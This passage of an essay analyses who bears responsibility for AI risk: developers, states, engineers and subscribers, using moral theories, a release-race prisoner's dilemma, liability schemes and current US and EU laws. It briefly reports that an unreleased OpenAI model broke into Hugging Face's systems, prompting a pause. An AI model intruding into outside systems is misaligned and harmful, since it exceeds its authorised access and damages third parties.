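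Brooks writes in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that Miller gives none of these connections automatic priority. Miller holds that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them, and that people have to rely on their intuitions about which matter more in a given case.

Miller had existing deprivation in mind, so applying his theory to AI requires treating serious danger, too, as something people must not leave unaddressed. The theory then explains why a government with no AI industry must protect its hospitals, because it is able to help the patients and belongs to the same political community. A foreign developer whose model hackers use to attack those hospitals can also have a duty at the same time, but for different reasons. It helped create the danger, has probably profited from the model, and may be at fault.

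Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory, states that are causally and morally responsible for suffering elsewhere may not have to remedy it. An AI developer could similarly argue that a rich government is better able to deal with the danger. But one can accept Miller's theory and reject this argument. If the government has to act first because people who need help can't wait, the developer's fault is still a reason for it to repay the cost.

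The lack of an algorithm is a more serious difficulty. Two fair-minded people can agree on every fact about the hospital and still disagree about who should pay, and the theory may not settle their dispute. The theory also leaves room for self-interest, and Miller observes that countries negotiating over climate change tend to choose whichever principle of justice suits them best. He thinks the debate is still useful, because no country can openly propose that everyone else should act while it does nothing.

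A single principle would give clearer answers, but some of them would be hard to accept. Under the risk-based principle, the government would have no duty to its patients. Under the ability principle, we would treat companies that sell dangerous models like those that sell protection. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams asks when companies should step in to advance justice, and also finds it too simple to choose actors by capacity alone. It seems better to make some hard judgements about how much each connection counts than to ignore connections that plainly matter.

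### Six actors compared

The table below applies four of the principles to typical members of six groups. The desert column assumes that desert depends on fault, since otherwise the column would largely repeat the one for risk creation.

| | Risk creation | Desert | Ability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | High: it trains and releases the models | High if it was careless, low if it took every reasonable precaution | High: it can test, alter or withhold a model | High if it makes a profit |
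| State that hosts developers | Some, through subsidies and its own use of AI | Depends on whether it ignored warnings | High: it can bind every developer in its territory | High: tax revenue, jobs and military power |
| State that hosts none | Very low | Very low | Moderate: it can protect its own hospitals but not alter foreign models | Moderate: it can use services developed elsewhere |
| AI engineer | Some, as part of a team | Depends on what she knew and did | Moderate: she can find flaws and report them | Moderate or high: her salary and perhaps shares |
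| Paying user | Very low unless she misuses the model | Very low unless she misuses it | Low | Low or moderate |
| Non-user | None or almost none | None | Low | Uncertain: she may gain a new medicine or lose her job |

Under all four principles, a profitable, careless developer usually bears more responsibility than a paying user. The principles often depend on the same facts, so their agreement supports this conclusion less strongly than agreement among independent principles would. For example, building powerful models creates risk, and it also gives a company expertise and, if the business succeeds, money. Still, someone who rejects one of the principles can reach the same conclusion through another.

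The principles differ most on the state that hosts no developers. It has almost no duty under risk creation or desert, but a substantial duty to its own people under ability. A careful developer whose system has an unforeseeable flaw has a duty under both ability and risk creation, but not under desert.

Assigning responsibility by benefit can even mean asking more of users than of developers. Suppose a developer sells subscriptions at a loss, while its customers get a service worth far more than they pay. Judged by benefit alone, the customers should pay for the safety work, even though the developer built the model. The developer could pass the cost on by raising its prices, but its engineers would still have to do the work, because only the developer's staff can alter the model.

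People in the same group can also differ in ability. Someone who owns a national newspaper but doesn't use AI can do more to draw attention to a danger than thousands of AI subscribers, although she has created none of the risk.

The sharpest conflict arises when a developer goes bankrupt after criminals have copied its model. The developer created the risk and may have been reckless, but it no longer has any staff or money. Because ought implies can, it can't have a duty to protect the public from the copies. That work then falls to governments and other companies that can do it, even if they had nothing to do with the model.

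## How should the duty be divided between firms and governments?

Developers and governments share a duty to prevent the theft of AI models, but they have different parts in it. A developer should guard its model even if no government orders it to. If the developer is careless, the government should order it to protect the model while it still has engineers and money, because it is too late once the company goes bankrupt.

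### Restraint and enforcement

An actor's first duty is restraint: it must not create excessive risk itself. Risk is excessive if the actor can't justify it to the people exposed or could reduce it at reasonable cost. A second duty is enforcement, or making sure others don't create such risk either. A developer shows restraint when it tests its model before release, while a regulator that fines a developer for skipping the tests is carrying out enforcement. The political theorist Simon Caney makes a similar distinction in climate ethics between cutting one's own emissions and getting others to cut theirs.

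Companies have a small part in enforcement. Anthropic now sets requirements for the partners that test its models, and a company that rents out computing power can refuse customers it has reason to think are reckless. But no company can fine a rival or force it to open its laboratory to inspection. Governments have those powers, so under the ability principle they bear most of the duty of enforcement.

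Governments also have a duty to show restraint, because they build, buy and promote AI themselves. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a US national security memorandum requires the Department of War and the intelligence agencies to review their buying procedures within 120 days and to quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. An army that used such a model to choose targets would endanger people at least as directly as the company that trained it.

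Governments are also poor at enforcing rules against themselves. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. And an agency that relies on a company's model has a reason not to suspend the model after an accident. The United States had the same conflict of interest with nuclear power, which a single agency both promoted and regulated until Congress voted in 1974 to separate the two jobs. A state that buys AI for war could similarly assign the checks to a body that has no part in buying it.

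### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Some people think companies must restrain themselves first, since they learn what a model can do long before legislators do. Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) describes a "pacing problem" in AI regulation, where developers may have moved on to something a rule doesn't cover by the time officials understand a system and agree on the rule.

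The US government has adopted a version of this view. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

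A promise can add to a company's duty, because breaking it wrongs the people who relied on it. But it doesn't relieve the government of its own. On Goodin's account of seeing to something, a government may leave the work to companies if it has good reason to believe they are doing it, checks on them, and steps in when they stop. Without a way to check, it would only be hoping that they kept their word. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for the government to step in.

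Others object that companies shouldn't decide how much danger the public accepts in return for how much benefit, because that is a political choice and voters can't remove a chief executive. Häggström's demand for democratic consent supports this view. The objection limits how much risk a company may impose without the public's permission, but a company doesn't need permission to be more careful than the law requires.

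The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay in *The New York Times Magazine* that an executive works for the company's owners and should make as much money for them as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. He wrote that an executive who spends the owners' money on a social cause is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the tax, which is a government's job. On this view, an AI developer should obey whatever safety laws exist and leave the rest to the legislature.

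Milton Friedman's argument works better against corporate charity than against a duty of safety. A woman who owns an explosives store has to keep it from blowing up the village, and she can't escape that duty by hiring a manager and telling him to maximise profit. Friedman's condition that businesses follow ethical custom may already cover such a case. His division of labour also assumes that legislators decide for themselves. A developer that has lobbied against a safety law can hardly argue that the legislature considered the matter and decided no law was necessary.

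### The price of being careful alone

A company that accepts its duty of restraint may lose money if its rivals don't accept theirs. Suppose developers A and B each have a model ready. Each can release its model now, adding 1,000 expected deaths, or delay release by six months to install a safeguard that cuts the figure to 500. The table gives invented profits for each company and the total expected deaths.

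| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns $6 billion, B earns $6 billion; 1,000 expected deaths | A earns nothing, B earns $8 billion; 1,500 expected deaths |
| **A releases now** | A earns $8 billion, B earns nothing; 1,500 expected deaths | A earns $3 billion, B earns $3 billion; 2,000 expected deaths |

If B waits, A earns $8 billion by releasing now and $6 billion by waiting. If B releases now, A earns $3 billion by also releasing now and nothing by waiting. Releasing now is more profitable for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both release now and earn $3 billion each, though each would have earned $6 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

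Ben Gil Friedman thinks AI developers are in roughly this position, because the first company to market may win customers, investment and perhaps geopolitical power. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

The table assumes that companies care only about profit. If the leaders of both companies would give up $2.5 billion to avoid releasing the more dangerous model, A's best choice depends on B's. When B waits, releasing now is worth only $5.5 billion to A, so A prefers to wait and earn $6 billion. When B releases now, releasing now is still worth $0.5 billion to A, while waiting earns it nothing. A will therefore wait if it can trust B to wait. But if B's leaders care only about profit, B will release its model now, and so will A.

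What a government has to do depends on what the companies care about. Two scrupulous companies might need only an inspector to assure each that the other is waiting for the safeguard before releasing. If the companies care only about profit, a fine of more than $3 billion for releasing without the safeguard would make waiting the better choice for each, whatever the other did.

### Does competition cancel a company's duty?

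Company A can't appeal to "ought implies can", because it is able to wait, even though it would lose money. Similarly, a haulage firm that can stay in business only by driving on bald tyres has to close, however many of its rivals drive on them. Even if B has already released its model, A still lowers the expected deaths from 2,000 to 1,500 by waiting.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, makes a better argument, based on the public's interest. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, suppose company A could discover a safety method that B would copy, preventing 800 deaths, but only if A kept up with B. Waiting would then save 500 people, but 800 others would die.

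On those figures, A should release its model. But A has an obvious interest in believing them, and in believing that a rival would otherwise take its place. If it wants outsiders to accept the argument, it should publish the evidence that its research depends on keeping up and that others adopt its methods.

The argument also applies only to precautions that would make a company lose its place at the frontier. A company can isolate a security test from the internet or tell the authorities about a serious accident without falling behind. Competition doesn't excuse neglecting such measures, which work regardless of what rivals do.

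If Company A really would lose too much by taking a precaution alone, competition changes its duty, and it should try to get both companies to wait. It can promise to wait if B does, let outsiders verify that it is waiting, and support a law that binds them both. A company that lobbies against such a law can no longer use competition to excuse its haste.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation of this kind with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development because he thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The writer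 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism about the risks more than he argues for it. Amodei's case depends heavily on that optimism, since someone who thought even careful development was very dangerous would want a law that stopped it.

Amodei also thinks a company can change its rivals' behaviour by example. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives some evidence that practices spread, reporting that 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published first. These companies copied a type of document, but they may not have copied the safeguards.

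### What developers promise about their rivals

Anthropic used to promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

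In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

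Neither promise covers a careless rival that is close behind, which is the situation company A faces when B releases early. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The promises also cover less than they appear to, because Anthropic will often lack clear evidence about what its competitors are doing.

Companies have nevertheless held back without a binding promise. Anthropic's six-week delay is one case. Three months earlier, OpenAI suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

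These pauses are evidence that competition leaves companies more freedom than the table suggests, at least for a few weeks. But both came after models had broken into outside systems, when a company had to consider its reputation as well as its market share. The pauses don't show how long either company would wait if a careless rival kept going.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has an escape clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

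If OpenAI applied those conditions strictly, the clause would permit very little. When company A follows B into an early release, the expected deaths rise from 1,500 to 2,000, an increase no honest assessor would call negligible. The clause is weak because OpenAI makes the assessment itself. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

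### How competition shaped the EU's first proposals

Governments also worry about rivals, which can affect whom they make responsible. Hedlund's *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* analyses EU documents from 2016 to April 2021, when the European Commission proposed its AI law. She found that officials consistently gave ethics and safety the highest priority, so long as these didn't hold back innovation. In 2017 the Commission wrote that no measure should "stifle innovation". An expert group it had appointed later recommended "responsible competitiveness", the idea that Europe could lead the world market by making its AI trustworthy. Hedlund concludes that ethics had become a way to compete.

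The expert group gave much of the responsibility to designers and engineers, whom it expected to build ethical rules into AI systems. They are well placed to correct a biased algorithm. But a company can use a technically sound system to spy on its staff, and better design won't necessarily prevent that. Officials also did not specify which values the engineers should build in.

The danger of AI that outsmarts people gradually disappeared from the documents. The expert group's draft guidelines of 2018 listed self-improving general AI as a possible long-term concern. The final version, a few months later, added that many others thought such concerns unrealistic. The Commission's proposal covered only problems that could reasonably be expected in the near future, so nobody received a duty to prevent that danger.

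Hedlund's method can show how often officials appealed to competition, but not whether competition made them drop the subject. Many people at the time sincerely believed such AI was far off. Hedlund also suggests other causes, including politicians' preference for problems that fall within their terms of office and the large number of industry representatives in the expert group. Her better-supported point is that officials gave companies two tasks that can conflict. A company that spends heavily on managing risk may do less for Europe's competitiveness, and the Commission never said explicitly which should take priority.

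### Who has which job under current laws

The final EU law went further than the proposal Hedlund studied. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*, it covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", whatever their users intend to do with them. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can add other models.

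Three US states have passed laws for the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, compares New York's law with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

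| Law | What the largest developers must do | Who checks, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models with systemic risk, reduce the risk, report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
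| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

These laws give developers duties of restraint and put public authorities in charge of most enforcement. They place almost no duties on private individuals, and the EU Act explicitly exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

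The American penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. That would not persuade company A to give up the $2 billion it gains by releasing early. The fine may still be enough to make companies publish their plans and report accidents, which is its purpose. California's law goes a little further by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, but each developer decides what to put in its framework.

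Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to satisfy these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI said its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires. A company can usually drop practices that go beyond the law at any time.

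The state laws may not last. According to AGORA, a database of AI policies, the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, but it is not yet law (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). One national rule would be easier for companies to follow than dozens of different ones. But if Congress removed the states' duties without enacting similar ones, nobody would have the job of enforcement.

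### When the damage is greater than the company

A government could instead let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this works less well for catastrophes, because no court can extract more money from a company than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay all the damages it owes.

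Ben Gil Friedman writes that the richest AI companies might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina (about $125 billion), but none could cover what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, which estimates put as high as $16 trillion.

A developer worth $1 trillion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $16 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $16 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would therefore be well worth the money to the public, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. In practice, the gap between damage and liability would be wider, because the company's value would collapse after the disaster, and if enough people died there might be no court to hear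 the case.

Weil's proposal for near misses tries to close the gap by collecting the money before a disaster. If the developer has about one near miss a year, or 1,000 for every disaster, a court could add $15 billion to the damages in each case, a thousandth of the $15 trillion that the company could never pay. The company already expects to lose $1 billion a year, so it would then face the full $16 billion and would be willing to pay $3 billion for a safeguard that prevents both the near misses and the disaster.

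The result depends on nearly all the near misses reaching court. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $1.5 billion for near misses and $1 billion for a disaster, and the $2.5 billion total is too little to make the safeguard worth buying. Van der Merwe and colleagues give reasons to expect such a shortfall. If a hacker steals someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Parties settle most lawsuits before judgment, and the rest can take years. A judge would also have to estimate how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

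Ben Gil Friedman proposes that when an AI company can't pay for all the harm it caused, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. He models the scheme on the funds that American insurers pay into when one of them fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

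If five developers like the one in the example had equal shares and one caused the disaster, each would pay $1 trillion, so the victims would receive $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The careless developer would still save only $1 billion a year by buying the safeguard. But its four rivals would also save $1 billion each, bringing the total to $5 billion, so they would have good reason to press it to buy the safeguard or to help pay for it. Ben Gil Friedman expects companies to inspect each other and share safety tools for this reason.

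The scheme still leaves $11 trillion of the damage unpaid. The five companies together would refuse a safeguard that cost $6 billion a year, even though it would prevent $16 billion in expected damage. Also, no government is likely to bankrupt four careful companies because of a fifth. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they think such liability is unfair.

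A company might take more risks if its rivals have to share the bill. Ben Gil Friedman answers that the rivals could be made to pay only after the company at fault had spent everything it had. He adds that liability already encourages such risk-taking, since the public bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay, and that other developers are better able than the public to do something about it. His formula for dividing the bill is less convincing because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its care. A developer that installed an expensive safeguard might owe as much as before.

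A careful developer can also complain that it is paying for somebody else's fault. That is a reason to let it recover the money later, and Ben Gil Friedman suggests treating its payment as a loan that the company at fault must repay. But a company ruined by a $16 trillion disaster could not repay much.

American nuclear law already shares costs similarly. If one reactor has a serious accident, the operators of all the others have to contribute to a common fund. Kierans and colleagues point out that the law caps the industry's total liability at the insurance available to it, but the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The United States therefore also licenses and inspects reactors. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise regard lawsuits as an addition to safety rules, and would probably choose the rules if they could have only one.

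### Can governments do the job?

Giving governments the duty to enforce the rules assumes they can fulfil it. One fear is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Industry had many seats on the EU's expert group, and according to GovAI, companies' own safety frameworks became a foundation for the laws in Europe, California and New York. Legislators had few other models to copy, so this isn't proof of capture. But rules based on what the leading companies already do will tend to suit those companies. Amodei's proposals deserve the same scrutiny, because a rich developer can meet a demanding law more easily than a new competitor.

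Lawsuits offer some protection because, as van der Merwe and colleagues argue, many courts in many states are harder to influence than one central agency. A legislature can also give outside researchers and the public access to the evidence, so that officials don't have to rely on what developers tell them.

Honest officials may also lack the knowledge they need to regulate well. Ben Gil Friedman warns that a rule for models above a fixed size will miss smaller models that become dangerous through better design, and the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries a similar risk. Detailed rules can also make people less careful. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that people in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. Governments therefore have reason to hire experts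 and revise their rules often. A developer also can't treat compliance as its whole duty, since it may know about a danger that no rule mentions.

Not every rule causes delay, which weakens the further objection that regulation will deprive people of useful inventions, such as models that help doctors. Kierans and colleagues say that strict documentation requirements for aircraft software have helped innovation by clarifying who is liable for what, but they offer little evidence that the same would happen with AI. Small companies have a better complaint, because the cost of an audit might ruin a small company while barely affecting a large one. New York's revenue threshold addresses this by exempting small companies, including any that build a dangerous model.

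Governments give most weight to the objection that other countries will carry on regardless. A country that slows down its own developers is in the same position as company A, and Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop. As with company A, competition may excuse a country from stopping alone, but it gives its government a duty to seek terms on which its rivals would slow down too.

The American government has so far shown little interest in a global arrangement. Common Dreams reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told an international meeting in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A government that rejects global governance and also refuses to regulate at home because of foreign competition is like a company that lobbies against a law that would have bound its rival.

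A state has a defence that the company lacks, because no higher authority can fine a state that cheats. States that distrust each other can still start with commitments that are easy to check. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give each country some of the information about the other that companies A and B lacked, though it wouldn't oblige either country to slow down.

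## What responsibility is left for private individuals?

A Claude subscriber has almost no legal duties concerning AI risks, but she has at least one moral duty, not to use the model to do harm. A man who uses it to break into a hospital's computers can't say that his act made no difference, because his act did the damage. It is less clear whether an honest customer has any duty concerning the risks a developer creates. Persson and Hedlund ask but don't answer whether people must avoid AI applications that sell their data to questionable businesses, and whether they must inform themselves about biased AI in policing and protest against it.

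### The Sunday drive

The best-known argument against such duties comes from climate ethics. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) looked for a defensible moral principle that would oblige individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions, and concluded that there isn't one. His example is a Sunday drive in a petrol-guzzling car for fun. He holds that an act normally causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, or if the act was enough to bring it about. The drive meets neither condition, because climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home and would not happen if he were the only person driving.

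Sinnott-Armstrong allows for exceptions. Suppose five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, and three of them could do it alone. A sixth person who joins in helps to kill the passenger, although the car would have gone over anyway. He says the cases differ because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, whereas the Sunday driver neither intends harm nor does anything unusual.

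A subscriber can argue the same way. If she cancels, the developer will release its next model anyway, and her fee alone could not have paid for it. She intends no harm, and paying for AI is no longer unusual.

Intention can't matter quite as much as this argument requires. University course notes on *It's Not My Fault* point out that someone who joined the pushers for the exercise, knowing about the passenger, would also be responsible for the death. A subscriber who knows that her developer is reckless is in a somewhat similar position, but her payment is less directly connected to any harm, because the developer's managers decide what to do with the money and a regulator may stop them.

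### A small chance of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) replies that an act which probably makes no difference may still have a small chance of making a large one. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th makes the butcher order another crate, and farmers then raise and slaughter 25 more chickens in miserable conditions. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher had ordered one just for her.

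A subscription might contribute to AI risk in proportion to the revenue it supplies. Suppose 100 million subscribers each pay a developer $240 a year, and this $24 billion is the only revenue funding a release that adds 1,000 expected deaths. Each subscription's share would be 1,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00001 expected deaths.

Suppose also that the developer enlarges its model by one step for every million subscribers, and that each step adds 10 expected deaths. A subscriber then has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a step, so her expected contribution is 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 deaths, which equals her share. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm from her subscription is $100.

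Her share and her effect match here only because the danger grows evenly with revenue. Kagan thinks that, in general, we can't tell what difference a person made from her share of a result. If five people save 25 lives and four of them could have done it without the fifth, each person's share is still five lives. If the fifth person counted that share as her effect, she would have a reason to stay with the group even when she could save someone else nearby.

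One subscription could have a far smaller effect than its share of the total effect. Investors may have already paid for the release, or may be willing to replace the revenue from customers who leave. Budolfson (2018) disputes Kagan's reply on similar grounds in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. He argues that the expected effect of a single purchase can be much lower than the average effect, for example when waste and spare stock absorb small changes in demand.

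The effect could also be larger. Suppose the developer will abandon the whole release if it loses too many subscribers, and there is a one-in-ten chance that losing a million would be enough. If every cut-off within that million is equally likely, each subscriber has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the outcome. Her expected contribution is then 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0001 deaths, ten times her share.

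Calculating shares this way also assigns all the danger to the people who pay. If the customers' shares add up to 1,000 deaths, none are left for the managers who decided to skip a safeguard, which is absurd. So the figure of 0.00001 is a poor measure of a subscriber's responsibility, even if it is a good estimate of her effect.

Finally, the figure leaves out benefits. Kagan's argument counts against a purchase only if the total harm from everyone's purchases outweighs the total good. If the model also helps doctors save 3,000 lives a year, a subscriber's share of the good is 0.00003 lives a year, three times her share of the danger, so Kagan's argument gives her no reason to cancel. Someone who objects to weighing benefits against harms in this way, because the people who benefit may not be the people at risk, needs another account of what the subscriber should do.

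### Helping without making the difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks an act can help even if it doesn't make the difference between one outcome and another. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she uses an example from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will be driven out to the men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel. If everybody keeps their pint for that reason, the cart will be empty. Nefsky holds that pouring in a pint can make progress towards relieving the men's thirst, and that this is a reason to do it.

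Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes helpful contributions from superfluous ones. In one of her examples, two people put a total of $15 into a vending machine to buy $4 granola bars for starving hikers. This buys three bars, and the machine gives no change. A third person has only a quarter, which would not be enough to buy a fourth bar, so she has no reason to add it.

The effect of cancelling a subscription depends on whether the outcome is still open. Cancelling can't prevent a release that investors have already paid for and customers have no power to stop. But if the developer will decide next year how much to spend on a more dangerous model, and its decision depends on revenue, cancelling could help.

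Some people would say the subscriber should cancel anyway, to show that she disapproves. Nefsky doubts that showing disapproval is reason enough by itself. A subscriber who only wants to express concern could hold up a banner and keep her subscription.

Nefsky's account explains why a person can have a reason to act, but that reason doesn't settle how much they must give up. Giving up a pint of water is easy for someone with a tap at home. Cancelling an AI subscription may be hard for a blind man who relies on the model to read his post, and his cancelling would help no more than anyone else's.

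Other philosophers base the reason on causing harm. *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases* (Torpman 2024) applies the test for causes that List mentions for committee votes. If a release needs $10 billion and customers supply $24 billion, every fee belongs to some group of fees that would cover the $10 billion but fall short without that fee. Each customer therefore helps to cause the release, although no single customer could have prevented it. Katz similarly argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that a purchase can help cause a company's wrongdoing without making any difference to it.

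This makes it very easy to count as a cause. Torpman concludes that a person can avoid contributing to harmful climate change only by emitting no greenhouse gases, which hardly anyone could manage. The same test would count the electricity company and the office cleaners among the causes of an AI release. They may all therefore have some reason to stop contributing, but they could reasonably give it very little weight.

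### Iris Marion Young's social connection model

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, doesn't try to trace each person's effect. Her main example is clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines, who hired a contractor, who divided the work among many factories. Some factories passed work on to people sewing at home. Workers at the end of such chains often receive less than 6% of the retail price. A factory owner can say, sometimes truthfully, that he would go out of business if he paid them more.

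The usual way to assign responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, is to look for someone whose voluntary act caused the harm. She keeps this model for clear wrongdoers, such as managers who hire thugs to beat workers. But punishing those managers doesn't remove the pressures that produce low wages and unsafe factories. She therefore adds a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not at fault. They can fulfil this responsibility only by acting together.

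According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), Young regarded this as a forward-looking political responsibility rather than a moral or legal one. Shoppers do nothing morally wrong by buying the clothes, but they should join others in fighting the injustice. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown develops Young's view into a responsibility to take part in global civil society, which includes campaigns, unions and other organisations outside the state.

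For Young, how much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Someone with more influence over a structure, such as the owner of a national newspaper, should do more to change it. So should someone who benefits from it and can change her habits without serious hardship. Interest matters because the people a structure harms often have the most to gain from changing it. A translator who has lost work to AI may therefore share the responsibility even though she is a victim. People have collective ability when they can act through an existing organisation. A union member can propose a motion on AI at the next meeting, while someone who belongs to no organisation has to start by finding allies.

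Young's model fits AI only in part. By her definition, a structural injustice puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while benefiting others. Biased policing and lost livelihoods may fit that definition, but a catastrophe would also threaten the shareholders who benefit from AI. Responsibility is also spread much more widely in the clothing trade than in AI development. Disney licensed products in more than 30,000 factories, while only a few companies train the most powerful AI models. This makes it easier to identify who created a risk, so there is less need for a theory that assigns responsibility without doing so.

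The model is more useful for explaining why those companies hurry. Customers who switch to the newest AI model, investors who want quick returns and voters who ignore the subject all reward speed, although none of them intends the danger. Young would say these groups share a responsibility to change those incentives. We can use her four considerations to show that the newspaper owner should do more than the translator, but not to determine when either has done enough.

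### Customers, voters and organisers

In *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, a study of climate responsibility, Hormio (2017) distinguishes what people owe as part of an unorganised crowd, such as consumers, from what they owe as members of an organised body, such as a state. She considers the second more important, because solving the problem requires organised bodies to act, and they won't unless enough members push them or another body forces them to. She also holds wealthy people directly responsible for their luxury emissions, but would judge their way of life as a whole rather than each purchase. By analogy, a subscriber might review once a year which AI developers she pays, and need not feel guilty each time she asks an AI a question.

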